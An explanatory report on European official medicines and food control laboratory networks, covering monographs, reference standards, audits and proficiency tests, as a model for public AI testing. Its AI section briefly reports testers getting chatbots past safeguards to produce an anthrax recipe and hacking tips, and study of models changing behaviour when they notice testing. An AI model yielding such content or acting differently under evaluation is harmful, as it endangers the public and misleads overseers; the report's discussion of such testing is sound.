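# Official control laboratory networks for medicines and food as models for shared public testing of AI

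## What official control laboratories do and why AI testers study them

Official control laboratories are public laboratories that test medicines, food and some other products for government authorities, independently of the companies that make or sell them. In Europe these laboratories have formed networks in which they agree on methods, check each other's competence, split specialist work and in many cases accept each other's results. The company that makes a product has more staff, equipment and knowledge for testing it than any one regulator has. Medicines and food regulators have faced this problem for decades, and the bodies that several governments now run to test artificial intelligence (AI) models face it too.

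An Official Medicines Control Laboratory (OMCL) is a public laboratory, independent of manufacturers, that a national authority appoints to test medicines. Denmark's OMCL filled 32 full-time posts in 2025, within an agency of about 650 people, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026). It called in 229 different finished medicines that year. A company had already tested each one, usually with methods written for that product alone.

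The public laboratory often needs the company's help to carry out its check. When an OMCL takes on a new test for a vaccine, the manufacturer supplies written procedures, critical reagents and reference material (Milne, 2025, *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*). The laboratory then shows that it can run the method properly, but does not try to prove again that the method works.

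### A second check, followed through two samples

Official control supplements the manufacturer's own testing. Authorities can select a medicine for independent testing at any time, before or after it goes on sale. EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs)* gives the absence of any conflict of interest as the reason for using public laboratories. A Danish case from 2025 shows what such testing can find.

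Inspectors at the Danish Medicines Agency had seen signs that one manufacturer was not following the rules, and they asked the agency's laboratory to look at its products. The medicines had passed the company's own quality control and were already on the Danish market. The laboratory tested two of them, and both fell within the limits the authorities had approved, but there was a problem with the company's test for one of them. Chemists measure a medicine against a reference standard, a characterised material that they dissolve in a set amount of solvent. The standard did not fully dissolve in the amount the approved method prescribed, so the data the company had submitted to show that its method worked came from a saturated solution. The company's laboratory had already changed the amount of solvent in its routine testing without asking the authorities or validating the new amount.

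The medicine met its limits, but part of the evidence behind it was unsound. This was fairly typical of 2025, when 61.8% of the Danish laboratory's controls ended with at least one adverse finding. Most findings concerned labelling, the next largest group concerned documentation, and none came from a failed laboratory analysis of an authorised medicine. The laboratory deliberately looks where it expects problems and counts a labelling fault as a finding, so the percentage is not the share of bad medicines in Denmark.

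Food samples usually take a different route. An inspector takes a sample from a producer, importer or shop and sends it to an official laboratory, which in food law means one appointed to analyse inspectors' samples. The laboratory reports to the food authority, which decides what to do. EU law treats dietary supplements as food, but a medicines laboratory may test them. In 2025 the Danish food and medicines authorities jointly sampled 24 supplements sold as sleep aids. These went to the medicines laboratory because the question was whether they contained undeclared pharmaceutical ingredients such as melatonin. The chemists separated the contents of each tablet, capsule or powder, identified them by molecular mass and found nothing undeclared.

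The laboratory had an approved file of methods and limits for the medicine, but only a suspicion and a general screening method for the supplements.

### Who does what

Seven kinds of body share this work.

| Body | Who appoints or runs it | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| National medicines agency | National government | Authorises medicines for its own market, inspects companies, handles recalls |
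| OMCL | National authority | Tests medicines independently of manufacturers |
| European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines and HealthCare (EDQM) | Council of Europe | Acts as secretariat of the OMCL network and supports the European Pharmacopoeia, the collection of binding quality standards for medicines |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | European Union | Assesses medicines for EU-wide authorisation, draws up the yearly list of these for testing, follows up findings with manufacturers |
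| Official laboratory | National food authority | Analyses the samples that food inspectors take |
| National reference laboratory (NRL) | EU member state | Coordinates the country's official laboratories in one field |
| EU reference laboratory (EURL) | European Commission | Leads on methods and comparison tests in one field, such as pesticide residues |

EU law arranges food control laboratories in tiers. *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires each national reference laboratory to take part in comparison tests organised by the EU laboratory above it and, where appropriate, to run similar tests for the official laboratories below it. Every member state has national reference laboratories, according to *National Reference Centres & Laboratories*, a guide from AGES, the Austrian food safety agency.

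The medicines system is less hierarchical. Its laboratories belong to their national authorities, and the EDQM coordinates them without being their superior. The EDQM is part of the Council of Europe, an organisation of states that is larger than the EU and separate from it, which is one reason the network reaches well beyond the EU.

### How the medicines network began

Most European countries had medicines control laboratories long before those laboratories formed a network. Michael Wierer, who headed one in Münster before he moved to Strasbourg, said in a 2025 EDQM podcast that each laboratory used to work through a long list of products on its national market, "completely separated" from the others. Wierer and colleagues abroad noticed that many of the same medicines were on sale in neighbouring countries, so several laboratories were doing the same work.

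The European Commission and the secretariat of the European Pharmacopoeia, which later became the EDQM, invited the laboratories' scientists to a first meeting in Strasbourg. The scientists wanted to learn how the others worked and to be able to rely on their results. For that they needed a common quality management system and secure databases for exchanging data. Wierer dates the network's creation to 1994. Miquel (2025), in *Fight against the counterfeiting of medicinal products in the OMCL Network*, writes that the Commission and the secretariat devised it in 1994 and the EDQM set it up in 1995.

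The network began joint testing in 1997 with a pilot on nine medicines authorised across the EU, many of which require techniques that few laboratories have. It now tests around 50 such medicines a year, and by Wierer's count it had tested 1,700 in all.

The network's formal name is the General European OMCL Network (GEON). In March 2025, according to Miquel, it had 68 member laboratories in 42 countries: every EU state except Malta, nine other European countries, and seven associate members outside Europe, including Australia, Canada and Singapore. Egypt joined that July, bringing the total to 69 laboratories in 43 countries, according to the Egyptian Drug Authority. The whole network can take part in quality assurance and proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse the same material and compare results. Other programmes, such as the testing of EU-wide medicines, are only for EU and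 European Economic Area countries, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *European laboratory cooperation* (2025).

### Frontier models and the people who test them

A general-purpose AI model is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text and other data. It can do many different tasks, such as answering questions, writing software and operating other programs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all make frontier models.

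An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations measure ability. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has set models a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Others test safeguards, the measures that should make a model refuse dangerous requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually produced a recipe after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The institute also studies whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

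Developers evaluate their own AI models, and academic groups, independent firms and governments evaluate them too. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that independent evaluators may have a conflict of interest if the developers they evaluate also pay them. They add that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and have to act on published scores, incident reports and press coverage.

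A government can narrow that gap by building its own testing body. Britain's AISI, one of the largest, reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. It has no regulatory power. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

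Its US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The usual definition of an OMCL stresses independence from manufacturers, but the American case shows why a testing body also needs some distance from the government of the day.

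These national bodies already meet in an international network and sometimes test a model jointly. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and *Article 84* of the AI Act also requires the Commission to designate "Union AI testing support structures".

Writers on AI evaluation have looked to older industries for guidance on public testing. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund AI evaluation as a public good, like measurement institutes and drug testing, and protect it by law from the interests of the companies being evaluated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more doubtful about relying on governments, because models change quickly, the work needs deep specialisation, and auditors often need lasting access to confidential material. It favours private auditors who work under public rules, as in financial auditing.

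A network of public laboratories partly answers that objection. Pooling could plausibly ease the shortage of specialists, since no country would have to cover every field. But it would not by itself make a developer grant access, which depends on law or on the company's consent, however many public bodies ask together.

### Three meanings of matching industry's capacity

Whether public bodies could match the developers' testing capacity depends on whether "match" means running as many tests, having equal skill, or being able to check the claims that matter. Later sections assess the medicines and food precedents against all three.

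Companies test every batch of medicine they sell. Public laboratories run far fewer tests, and mostly do not try to match industry. In 2023 their network completed about 1,300 testing projects on medicines that several countries had approved together, according to the EDQM's annual report for that year, *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*. The laboratories choose what to test by risk. The Danish model, for example, ranks products by factors such as consumption, complaints, earlier findings and the time since the last control. The main exception is official batch release, in which a public laboratory checks each batch of certain vaccines and blood products before sale.

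For AI, the cost of a single test may matter more than the number of tests. Evaluators usually cap the steps, time or money that a model may use on a task. AISI explained in March 2026 that raising these caps had until recently made little difference, because models soon got stuck. In July it reported that higher caps raised the measured ability of frontier models in several fields. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A public body with a small computing budget could therefore run every test on its list and still underestimate what the model can do.

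An outside tester with enough money may still lack the developer's skill. Much of the skill in AI testing lies in elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or adapting a model so that a test shows its full ability. A developer has worked with its model for months and knows its quirks, whereas an outside tester may have had it for a few days. Poor elicitation tends to make a model look less capable than it is, and therefore safer when the worry is dangerous abilities. A medicines laboratory is better placed because it can start from the manufacturer's written method and use proficiency tests to check whether its own staff get the right answer.

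Being able to check the claims that matter is the most modest aim, and probably the closest to what official control does in practice. The public body picks out the few statements a decision depends on and tests them independently. The Danish laboratory did not need the manufacturer's resources to establish that a validation report was based on a saturated solution. AISI's testers also did not need OpenAI's resources to break through the safeguards of its newest chatbot in about six hours and get hacking tips from it.

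Both of those checks found a fault, though, and that takes only one good counterexample. Confirming a claim is harder. If a developer states that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, a tester who fails to get such help has shown little unless they seriously tried, with skilled people and a large computing budget. To check claims of that kind, a public body would need much of the skill and computing power that the more ambitious aims require.

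## Writing common test methods and reference standards

A public laboratory can check a company's result only if both measure the same thing in the same way. For medicines in Europe, the common standard is the European Pharmacopoeia. It is legally binding in 39 European states, and about 130 countries apply its texts, according to the *Quality & use of medicines* chapter of the EDQM's 2023 annual report.

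The European Pharmacopoeia has two main kinds of text. General chapters describe techniques, such as measuring the water in a powder. Monographs set the tests and limits that a substance or product must meet. Most monographs cover one substance, but a few general ones apply to a whole class. The ninth edition, from 2016, had 2,343 monographs and 359 general texts, according to GaBI Online's *The European Pharmacopoeia monographs for biotherapeutic products*.

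### One monograph, part by part

Fludrocortisone acetate is a steroid that doctors prescribe to people whose adrenal glands make too little hormone. Its monograph covers the active ingredient before a company turns it into tablets.

The first test is identification, which confirms that the powder is the right substance. For organic substances of this type, chemists usually shine infrared light on the sample and compare its absorption pattern with that of a reference standard. When related substances have patterns too similar to tell apart, the EDQM's *Technical guide for the elaboration of monographs* (2022) recommends adding another simple test, such as the melting point. Identification tests only have to distinguish the substance from other pharmaceutical ingredients on the market, so a chemist with a completely unknown powder would need other methods.

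The monograph also limits impurities, which chemists usually measure by liquid chromatography. They pump the dissolved sample through a packed column, and its components come out at different times. A detector records each component as a peak whose area indicates the amount. *Impurity Control in the European Pharmacopoeia* (Barth, 2023) gives the limits for fludrocortisone acetate: no single impurity may exceed 1.0%, all impurities together may not exceed 1.5%, and the chemist disregards anything below 0.05%. The monograph does not list the impurities that its test can detect.

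The last test is usually the assay, which measures how much of the active ingredient is present. Its limits depend on the method. Titration, in which the chemist adds a measured reagent until a reaction is complete, is very precise, and the usual limits are 99.0% to 101.0%. The result may include some impurities as active ingredient, so titration is suitable only where the other tests are specific enough to detect them. For chromatography, the upper limit is normally 102.0%, and the lower limit can be under 98.0% to allow for impurities that the authorities have accepted. The upper limits are above 100% because no measurement is exact.

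### From proposal to legal force

The European Pharmacopoeia Commission, made up of delegations from the member states, decides which monographs to write. The EDQM then looks for companies that make the substance and asks for their approved specifications, batch results and samples. A group of experts writes a draft, and at least two laboratories verify the methods. One of the laboratories may belong to the company that supplied the method.

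For a medicine with a single manufacturer, often one still under patent, the Commission uses a separate route. The EDQM's *Elaborate a monograph Procedure 4* sets out the steps:

1. The manufacturer submits data and material for testing.
2. Experts from public authorities and laboratories review the data and prepare a draft with EDQM staff.
3. The EDQM's own laboratory, a national pharmacopoeia authority or an OMCL tries out the methods.
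4. The EDQM publishes the draft in *Pharmeuropa*, its free online journal, for at least three months of public comment.
5. National authorities collect the comments, and the experts revise the draft or publish it again for another round.
6. The Commission adopts or rejects the text.

The consultation matters to manufacturers because the final text will bind them. *Biotherapeutic products in the European Pharmacopoeia* advises them to test their own products against the draft while they can still get problems fixed.

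Users of the European Pharmacopoeia previously had six months between a text's publication and its entry into force. The EDQM extended this to nine months (*Ph. Eur. publication schedule evolves to better meet users' needs*, 2025), starting with Issue 13.1, which was due out in April 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. Issue 13.2 followed in July, and its new and revised texts take effect on 1 April 2027. They include monographs on the cancer drug alectinib and its capsules (European Pharmacopoeia, *New Content, Issue 13.2*, 2026). Corrections of errors apply sooner, by the end of the month after publication.

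Under the old schedule, publication came about six months after adoption. If that gap has not changed, a new text now takes legal force about 15 months after adoption, not counting the time for drafting and consultation. AI developers often replace their leading models sooner than that, so an AI testing network would need a faster way to agree on methods.

The Commission can move faster in an emergency. In 2022 and 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued alerts about medicines in Africa and Asia that contained the poisons ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol. The Commission adopted a revised monograph on propylene glycol, a common ingredient of syrups, and the EDQM put it online at once, so laboratories had the new method before they were required to use it.

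### Making and replacing reference standards

Many written methods, including the infrared test and most assays by chromatography, also require a sample of the real substance for comparison. The EDQM obtains candidate material, usually from manufacturers, and establishes it as a chemical reference standard. It then stores the standard and sells it to public and company laboratories.

A standard for identification only has to be the right substance, but a standard for an assay also needs an assigned content. The EDQM's guide gives a simple formula for a provisional value:

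content (%) = [100 − (water + solvents)] × chromatographic purity (%) ÷ 100

If a material contains 0.4% water and 0.1% solvents, and chromatography shows the rest to be 99.6% pure, its content is 99.5 × 99.6 ÷ 100, or 99.1%.

Standards for impurities are harder to obtain, since manufacturers try to make as little of an impurity as possible. When supplies are short, the EDQM may distribute what its guide calls a "dirty sample", a batch of the medicine that already contains the impurity, or it may add a small amount of the impurity to a clean batch. Either sample lets a chemist see where the impurity's peak appears.

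This approach does not work for many biological medicines, such as vaccines and blood products. They are often complex mixtures, and laboratories need to know their effect, which a chemist cannot work out from weight and purity. Laboratories instead compare each product with a biological reference preparation, a batch of similar material whose strength several laboratories have measured together.

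One such preparation contains genetic material from the hepatitis C virus. Laboratories that screen donated plasma run it alongside their samples, and if their test misses the virus in the preparation, they know the test has failed. The first batch dates from 1999. When it had almost run out, 15 laboratories from Europe and beyond took part in a study to calibrate the second, as *EDQM's new Reference Substance for Hepatitis C Virus* reports. A replacement has to match the old batch closely or have a carefully adjusted value. Otherwise the same plasma could give different results after the change.

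Replacement makes up much of the routine work. In January 2026 alone, the EDQM (2026) released three new standards and 17 replacement batches.

Studies like the one on hepatitis C belong to the Biological Standardisation Programme, which the European Commission and the Council of Europe set up by contract in 1991. It establishes biological reference preparations and develops test methods, especially ones that use fewer animals or none. The programme ran 21 projects in 2023 and completed six. Halder (2018) describes how the programme validates a new method. The organisers first collect and check the study materials, then compare the new method's results with those from the existing animal test. Finally, 10 to 20 participants, usually quality control laboratories, try the method in a joint trial. The comparison and the trial usually take one and a half to three years.

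Laboratories also have to analyse their readings in the same way. To measure the potency of a vaccine, for example, a laboratory may test several dilutions of the vaccine and of the reference preparation, then calculate their relative strength. Different statistical models can produce different answers from the same readings, so the EDQM developed CombiStats, a program that follows the pharmacopoeia's chapter on these calculations. It issued 960 licences for the program in 2023, and laboratories in 68 countries use it. Sharing the program makes it easier for one country to accept another's result, because both can rule out the calculations as the cause of any difference.

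### Calculating the content of a tablet

Sitagliptin is a diabetes medicine. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), the American counterpart of the European collection, requires in *Sitagliptin Tablets* that the tablets contain 95.0% to 105.0% of the amount on the label. Suppose a laboratory wants to check a batch of 100 mg tablets. The readings in this example are made up, but the calculation method is the usual one.

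The chemist dissolves 25.8 mg of the reference standard in 100 mL of solvent. The standard is a salt that also contains water, so only 77.5% of its weight is sitagliptin. The solution therefore contains 25.8 × 0.775 ÷ 100 = 0.200 mg of sitagliptin per millilitre.

The chemist then crushes several tablets, takes powder equal to the average weight of one tablet and dissolves it in 500 mL. The chemist runs both solutions through the same instrument under the same conditions. The standard gives a peak area of 1,250,000 and the tablet solution gives 1,215,000.

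content = (tablet peak ÷ standard peak) × concentration of standard × volume of tablet solution

content = (1,215,000 ÷ 1,250,000) × 0.200 mg/mL × 500 mL = 97.2 mg

This is 97.2% of the amount on the label, so the batch passes. (AI evaluators can calculate a score just as exactly, but they have no agreed limits to compare it with.)

The result depends heavily on the assigned content of the standard. Suppose the standard had absorbed moisture in storage and was actually 75.0% sitagliptin. The tablets would then contain about 94% of the labelled amount and should have failed. Every laboratory using that standard would make the same error, so their results would agree. Agreement between laboratories is therefore weak evidence that a result is right if they all depend on the same faulty material.

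Written methods contain mistakes too. After comments from users, USP proposed revising its *Sitagliptin Tablets* monograph because it gave the wrong order in which two impurities leave the column. A laboratory that relied on the published order could have mistaken one for the other. The proposal would also lower the permitted variation between repeat measurements in the assay from 2.0% to 1.0%, because modern equipment can meet the tighter limit.

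### A public method or the company's own

A medicine usually reaches the market before it has a monograph, and the laboratory then tests it using the company's authorised method. Even when a monograph exists, a company may use a different method if it can show that the results are comparable.

The company's method has the advantage of fitting the product, because the company knows how it makes the medicine, which impurities are likely and which other ingredients might interfere with a measurement. A public method has to work for several manufacturers, whose products may contain different impurities, and it sometimes does not suit a good medicine. The EDQM explains that if a tablet fails the monograph's test of how quickly it dissolves but an authority still considers it fit for approval, the authority has to inform the Commission, which can then revise the monograph.

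A public monograph lets a laboratory test ten manufacturers' versions of a medicine with one method and one set of standards. Anyone with a licence can read it, including a competitor or a laboratory outside Europe, and users do not normally have to validate the method again. However, the EDQM does not publish the validation reports it receives, so users have to take part of the evidence on trust.

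The limits in a public monograph can be looser or stricter than a company's own. Where authorities have approved several limits for the same impurity, the rule in the EDQM's guide is to use the highest, which favours the least pure of the approved products. But the experts also look at what manufacturers actually achieve. In an example from Barth, the approved limit for an impurity was 0.2%, none of 15 batches contained more than 0.06%, and the proposed limit was 0.10%.

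The monograph seems the better choice for a network of public laboratories when several companies make the same product. When a new product has only one manufacturer, the laboratories may have no alternative to the company's method. Frontier AI models are closer to the second case, although a test of what a model can do need not depend on how the developer built it.

### Old limits and unknown impurities

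The monograph on fludrocortisone acetate shows how a standard can become outdated. It allows up to 1.0% of any single impurity. Under the general monograph on pharmaceutical substances, a manufacturer must identify an impurity above 0.10% wherever possible, and must justify its safety above 0.15%. So a sample could meet the limits in its own monograph and still fall well short of current requirements. The general monograph also applies, but a reader who consults only the specific one would miss its stricter limits. The fludrocortisone acetate monograph was under revision in 2023.

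Methods can also stay in use long after better ones appear. Since 1986, the pharmacopoeia has included a test for fever-causing contamination in which laboratories inject the product into rabbits and check whether their temperature rises. In June 2021 the Commission promised to replace the test within five years, which meant revising 59 texts that referred to it. In November 2024 it decided to remove the chapter on the test, according to the EDQM's *Outcome of the 181st session of the European Pharmacopoeia Commission, March 2025* (2025).

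A more serious weakness is that experts design impurity tests around the impurities they know about. If a company does not provide information and samples for its manufacturing route, the monograph may not cover the resulting impurities. Chromatography sometimes reveals an unexpected peak, and the EDQM tells its authors not to make the tests too narrow. But a substance will go unnoticed if the detector does not respond to it or the amount is too small. This happened with nitrosamines, which probably cause cancer. When laboratories found them in certain blood pressure medicines in 2018, the monographs on those medicines' active ingredients had no test for them.

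The rules make manufacturers responsible for closing part of this gap. Manufacturers must judge whether the monograph suits their product and develop a further test if the monograph does not control a new impurity. An authority can also demand stricter specifications. These provisions help only once somebody has reason to suspect an impurity.

### Who pays and who writes

Users pay for part of the system by buying 365-day licences from the EDQM to read the pharmacopoeia online and by buying the reference standards. The European Commission and the Council of Europe finance the Biological Standardisation Programme, and other countries may contribute. Much of the most valuable work does not appear in these budgets, because manufacturers supply data and samples and experts volunteer their time.

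There were 955 such experts in 61 groups in 2023. The Commission appointed more than a thousand for the 2025–2028 term, from authorities, industry, universities and elsewhere, according to the EDQM's *Congratulations to appointed Experts and Chairs* (2026).

The obvious objection is that companies help write the rules for their own products. An industry expert might favour limits that their employer already meets, or a method that causes trouble for a competitor. The risk looks greatest when a product has only one manufacturer. For example, the monograph on sitagliptin tablets began as a pilot text that a working party drew up "in close collaboration with the innovator", according to PharmTech's *Finished product monographs*.

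The main safeguard is that company experts do not sit in the group that handles single-manufacturer texts. *The role of European Pharmacopoeia monographs in setting quality standards* says the group includes only representatives of regulators and national pharmacopoeia bodies. Public laboratories also try out the methods, and competitors can object during the consultation.

These safeguards work fairly well against a biased limit, because outsiders can see the limit and test samples against it. They are less effective against missing information, because the experts can check the data and samples a manufacturer sends but may never learn of an impurity it leaves out.

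## Accreditation, joint audits and proficiency tests as grounds for trusting another laboratory

Two laboratories can follow the same written method, use the same reference standard and still get different results, for example because one has a badly calibrated balance or an analyst who runs the test only once a year. Such differences matter most where the law requires a country to accept another country's result. Under the EU rules on official batch release, as Milne summarises them, a member state may require a public laboratory to check each batch of a vaccine, but if another member state's laboratory has already checked the batch, the first state must recognise that result.

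The duty to accept another country's certificate saves work, but it does not ensure that the certificate is correct, and it removes the safeguard of repeated testing. If every country tested every batch, one laboratory's mistake would affect one market, and a neighbour might well notice it. When all of them rely on a single test, the same mistake can let a weak vaccine into every market.

The EU adopted its law on the batch release of vaccines and blood products in 1989. Staff of Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration, whose laboratories belong to the OMCL network, write in *參加「2024 年歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)暨歐盟生物藥品官方批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」* (許, 岳 and 范, 2024) that national laboratories then needed a way to recognise each other's work. Today laboratories base this recognition on accreditation, audits by other laboratories and proficiency tests.

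### What accreditation examines

Accreditation is a formal decision by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. Each EU country has one national accreditation body. These bodies belong to the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), whose members recognise each other's accreditations.

The assessors judge testing laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The current edition covers the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories of any size, according to its co-publisher, the IEC (2017). In LabOnline's *Calibration standard moves to final stage of revision*, Warren Merkel, who helped to lead the revision, said the standard addresses staff competence, the calibration and maintenance of equipment, and the processes that produce the data. The standard also requires management to protect the laboratory's work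 from commercial and financial pressure.

The check on sitagliptin tablets in the previous section found 97.2% of the labelled amount. An assessor could ask for the calibration record of the balance that weighed the reference standard, proof that the analyst had learned the method, and the original peak areas, but would not normally repeat the analysis. Accreditation therefore shows that a laboratory works in a way that should give correct results, but does not confirm any particular result.

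Assessors also examine only a sample of a laboratory's activities and may miss some faults, as Israel's accreditation body acknowledges in ILAC's *News from ISRAC*. Accreditation also has a defined scope. The Danish OMCL has been accredited since 1995 for a specific list of methods, mainly from the European Pharmacopoeia. Anyone relying on its results should check that the method used is on the list.

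ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories of every kind and does not address the particular problems of testing medicines. EDQM's *Preface and Notes for Use of OMCL QMS Documents* (2023) explains that, outside batch release, an OMCL applies different methods to different products from day to day. It often has very little sample material, so it must choose which tests to run, and sometimes it must work out what an unknown product contains. The network has therefore written its own guidelines, for example on checking balances and on confirming a result outside the authorised limits. These are not legally binding, but a laboratory that departs from one must justify doing so.

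Assessors who do not know the field can also object to normal practice. According to 許 and colleagues, some have asked OMCLs why they do not fully validate the pharmacopoeia's methods before using them. One laboratory resolved the objection by explaining to its assessor how a monograph is developed, including how its methods are validated.

### A joint audit from the first day to the certificate

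In a mutual joint audit, organised by the EDQM, auditors from other OMCLs inspect one OMCL's quality system. The network began with advisory visits in 1997 and held the first trial audits in 2000. The auditors check the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the network's guidelines and the European Pharmacopoeia.

The EA (2023) and the EDQM have jointly described the audit procedure. An EDQM coordinator, who is also an auditor, usually leads a team from the network's laboratories. The team's size depends on how much there is to inspect. The audit typically takes three days. After an opening meeting, the team spends two days examining the management system and the technical work in parallel. On the third day it lists the non-conformities (requirements the laboratory does not meet), drafts the report and presents it at a closing meeting, where the auditors and the laboratory agree on the non-conformities.

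Within a week, the laboratory receives a form for each non-conformity. It then has four weeks to propose corrective actions, which the auditors must approve, and should normally complete them within eight months. The EDQM issues its certificate, called an attestation, only after the laboratory has carried out every agreed action, so even a small finding can delay it.

The Czech laboratory's one-page certificate, EDQM's *OMCL Network Quality Management System Attestation* (2025), names the two departments the auditors inspected, analytical chemistry and biological methods, and refers to the audit report for details. The EDQM signed it on 21 November 2025, and it is valid until 9 April 2029.

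Those dates probably reflect a reform. An attestation lasts four years, and in 2024 the four years still started when the EDQM issued it. Many laboratories let their attestations expire before renewing them and kept using the audit logo. The gap between expiry and renewal averaged nine months from 2015 to 2023. The EDQM proposed starting the four years at the closing meeting, cutting the time for corrections from eight months to six, and allowing laboratories to book the next audit earlier. The Czech attestation expires less than three and a half years after it was signed, which suggests that the EDQM has made the first change.

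The EDQM counted 239 joint audits and 52 advisory visits from 1997 to the end of 2023. Of the 16 audits in 2023, it lists 15 as full reassessments and one as a surveillance audit. The Czech audit was number 06/25. If that means the sixth of 2025, the total had reached at least 245 by then, not counting any from 2024.

Auditing all 69 member laboratories every four years would take about 17 audits a year, roughly the number the network carried out in 2023. But some members have no current attestation and rely on national accreditation.

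### Why laboratories want both checks

Under the network's rules, an OMCL may choose accreditation or joint audits, and many have both. The Danish laboratory received its first attestation in 2011, 16 years after its accreditation. In 2023 the EDQM's team and DANAK, the Danish accreditation body, audited the laboratory together.

A joint visit takes place only if the laboratory proposes it. The two teams try to agree on a single list of non-conformities and preferably write a single report. If their deadlines for corrections differ, the stricter one applies. Each body still makes its own decision and issues its own certificate. The laboratory has to prepare only once, and the peer auditors work alongside people from outside the network.

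The choice between accreditation and joint audits has recently become contentious. In 2024 the WHO added the medicines regulators of the EU and European Economic Area, as a group, to its list of authorities whose work other countries can rely on. 鄧 and 侯 (2025), in *赴挪威參加「歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)年會暨歐盟生物藥品批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」*, report on the discussion at the OMCL network's next annual meeting. The WHO accepts laboratories with a joint audit attestation but does not consider national accreditation enough by itself. Of the 51 OMCLs in the region, 17 had accreditation but no valid attestation.

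One proposal was that every OMCL should have at least one joint audit. Some laboratories objected that accreditation bodies already examine their quality systems and that the network has always treated accreditation and joint audits as equivalent. The officials who deal with the WHO agreed to pass on these concerns.

The WHO seems to have the better argument about the content of the checks. Accreditation bodies may use the network's guidelines when they assess an OMCL, but a national accreditation does not necessarily cover those guidelines or the pharmacopoeia. Accreditation is stronger on independence, since the assessors' own laboratories do not depend on the outcome. A laboratory with both accreditation and a joint audit can answer doubts about the auditors' knowledge and independence.

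### Scoring a laboratory's answers

Proficiency tests complement audits of how a laboratory works by checking its results. The organiser sends the same material to every participant and compares each result with an assigned value, the best available estimate of the right answer. OMCLs take part in the EDQM's tests for free, and other laboratories can pay to join. The EDQM had organised 244 tests by May 2024.

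For a measured quantity, organisers commonly use the z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation for proficiency assessment

The standard deviation here is the spread the organiser considers acceptable for that test. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score further from zero is questionable, or unsatisfactory if it is 3 or more in either direction.

Suppose the assigned content of a sample is 98.0%, the standard deviation is 0.8 and a laboratory reports 99.9%.

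z = (99.9 − 98.0) ÷ 0.8 = 2.4

The result is questionable, and the laboratory should look for a cause, though it may not find one. If results follow a normal distribution with that spread, about one competent laboratory in 20 will score outside ±2 by chance, but only about three in 1,000 will score outside ±3.

The verdict also depends on the standard deviation the organiser chooses. The same result would score 1.9 and pass if that were 1.0, but would score 3.2 and fail if it were 0.6.

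In the EDQM's first proficiency test, in 1994, 41 laboratories measured how a sample absorbed ultraviolet light, and only 27 had satisfactory z-scores. Figures from the two Taiwanese reports show that results since then have varied widely with the type of test.

| Test | Year | Satisfactory | Not satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet absorption | 1994 | 27 of 41 | 34% |
| Potency of influenza vaccine | 2023 | 8 of 14 | 43% |
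| Hepatitis C virus, genetic test | 2024 | 23 of 24 | 4% |
| Total protein in immunoglobulins | 2024 | 17 of 21 | 19% |
| Prekallikrein activator in albumin | 2024 | 20 of 27 | 26% |

The last of these tests concerned albumin, a blood protein that hospitals give by infusion. The laboratories measured prekallikrein activator, an impurity that can make a patient's blood pressure fall. All 27 used a reaction that produces a colour, but with different reagents. About two thirds let the reaction run for the ten minutes given in the pharmacopoeia, while others let it run for up to an hour. Seven laboratories failed, including four of the 18 OMCLs. 鄧 and 侯 do not link the failures to particular variations in the method.

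That is a high failure rate for a network whose members accept each other's results on blood products. It shows that accreditation or an attestation alone does not establish that a laboratory can perform a difficult test. The four OMCLs were not necessarily releasing albumin on bad data, since a laboratory can take part without testing albumin for the market.

Fifteen laboratories sent in results for the influenza test, and the organisers left one ungraded because it did not run the test routinely. Eight of the other 14 had satisfactory results, or 12 if slightly too scattered results are accepted. The hepatitis C test looks much easier. Laboratories only have to report whether the virus is present, and the EDQM repeats the exercise every year.

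A failed test is useful if the laboratory acts on it. The Danish OMCL got satisfactory results in all six numbered EDQM studies it reported for 2025, but an unacceptable result in a separate comparison on particle contamination. It investigated the failure and obtained an acceptable result during the investigation.

### What a good score can hide

Laboratories usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. They can give the sample to their best analyst, repeat the measurement more often than usual or, at worst, get the answer from someone else. CMS, the US agency that oversees clinical laboratories, tries to prevent this. Its *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories* requires the analyst and the director to sign a statement that they tested the samples in the same way as patients' specimens. This does not always work. CMS's 2019 register of sanctions includes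 a laboratory that had intentionally referred its test samples elsewhere, and whose certificate CMS limited for two hormone tests.

The EDQM also sends out products without saying what is in them. In a recent round, 28 OMCLs received four tablets each and had to identify the active substance by any method they chose. The Danish laboratory correctly identified it as doxycycline, an antibiotic. Withholding the contents stops a laboratory from preparing for one known substance, although its staff still know they are being tested.

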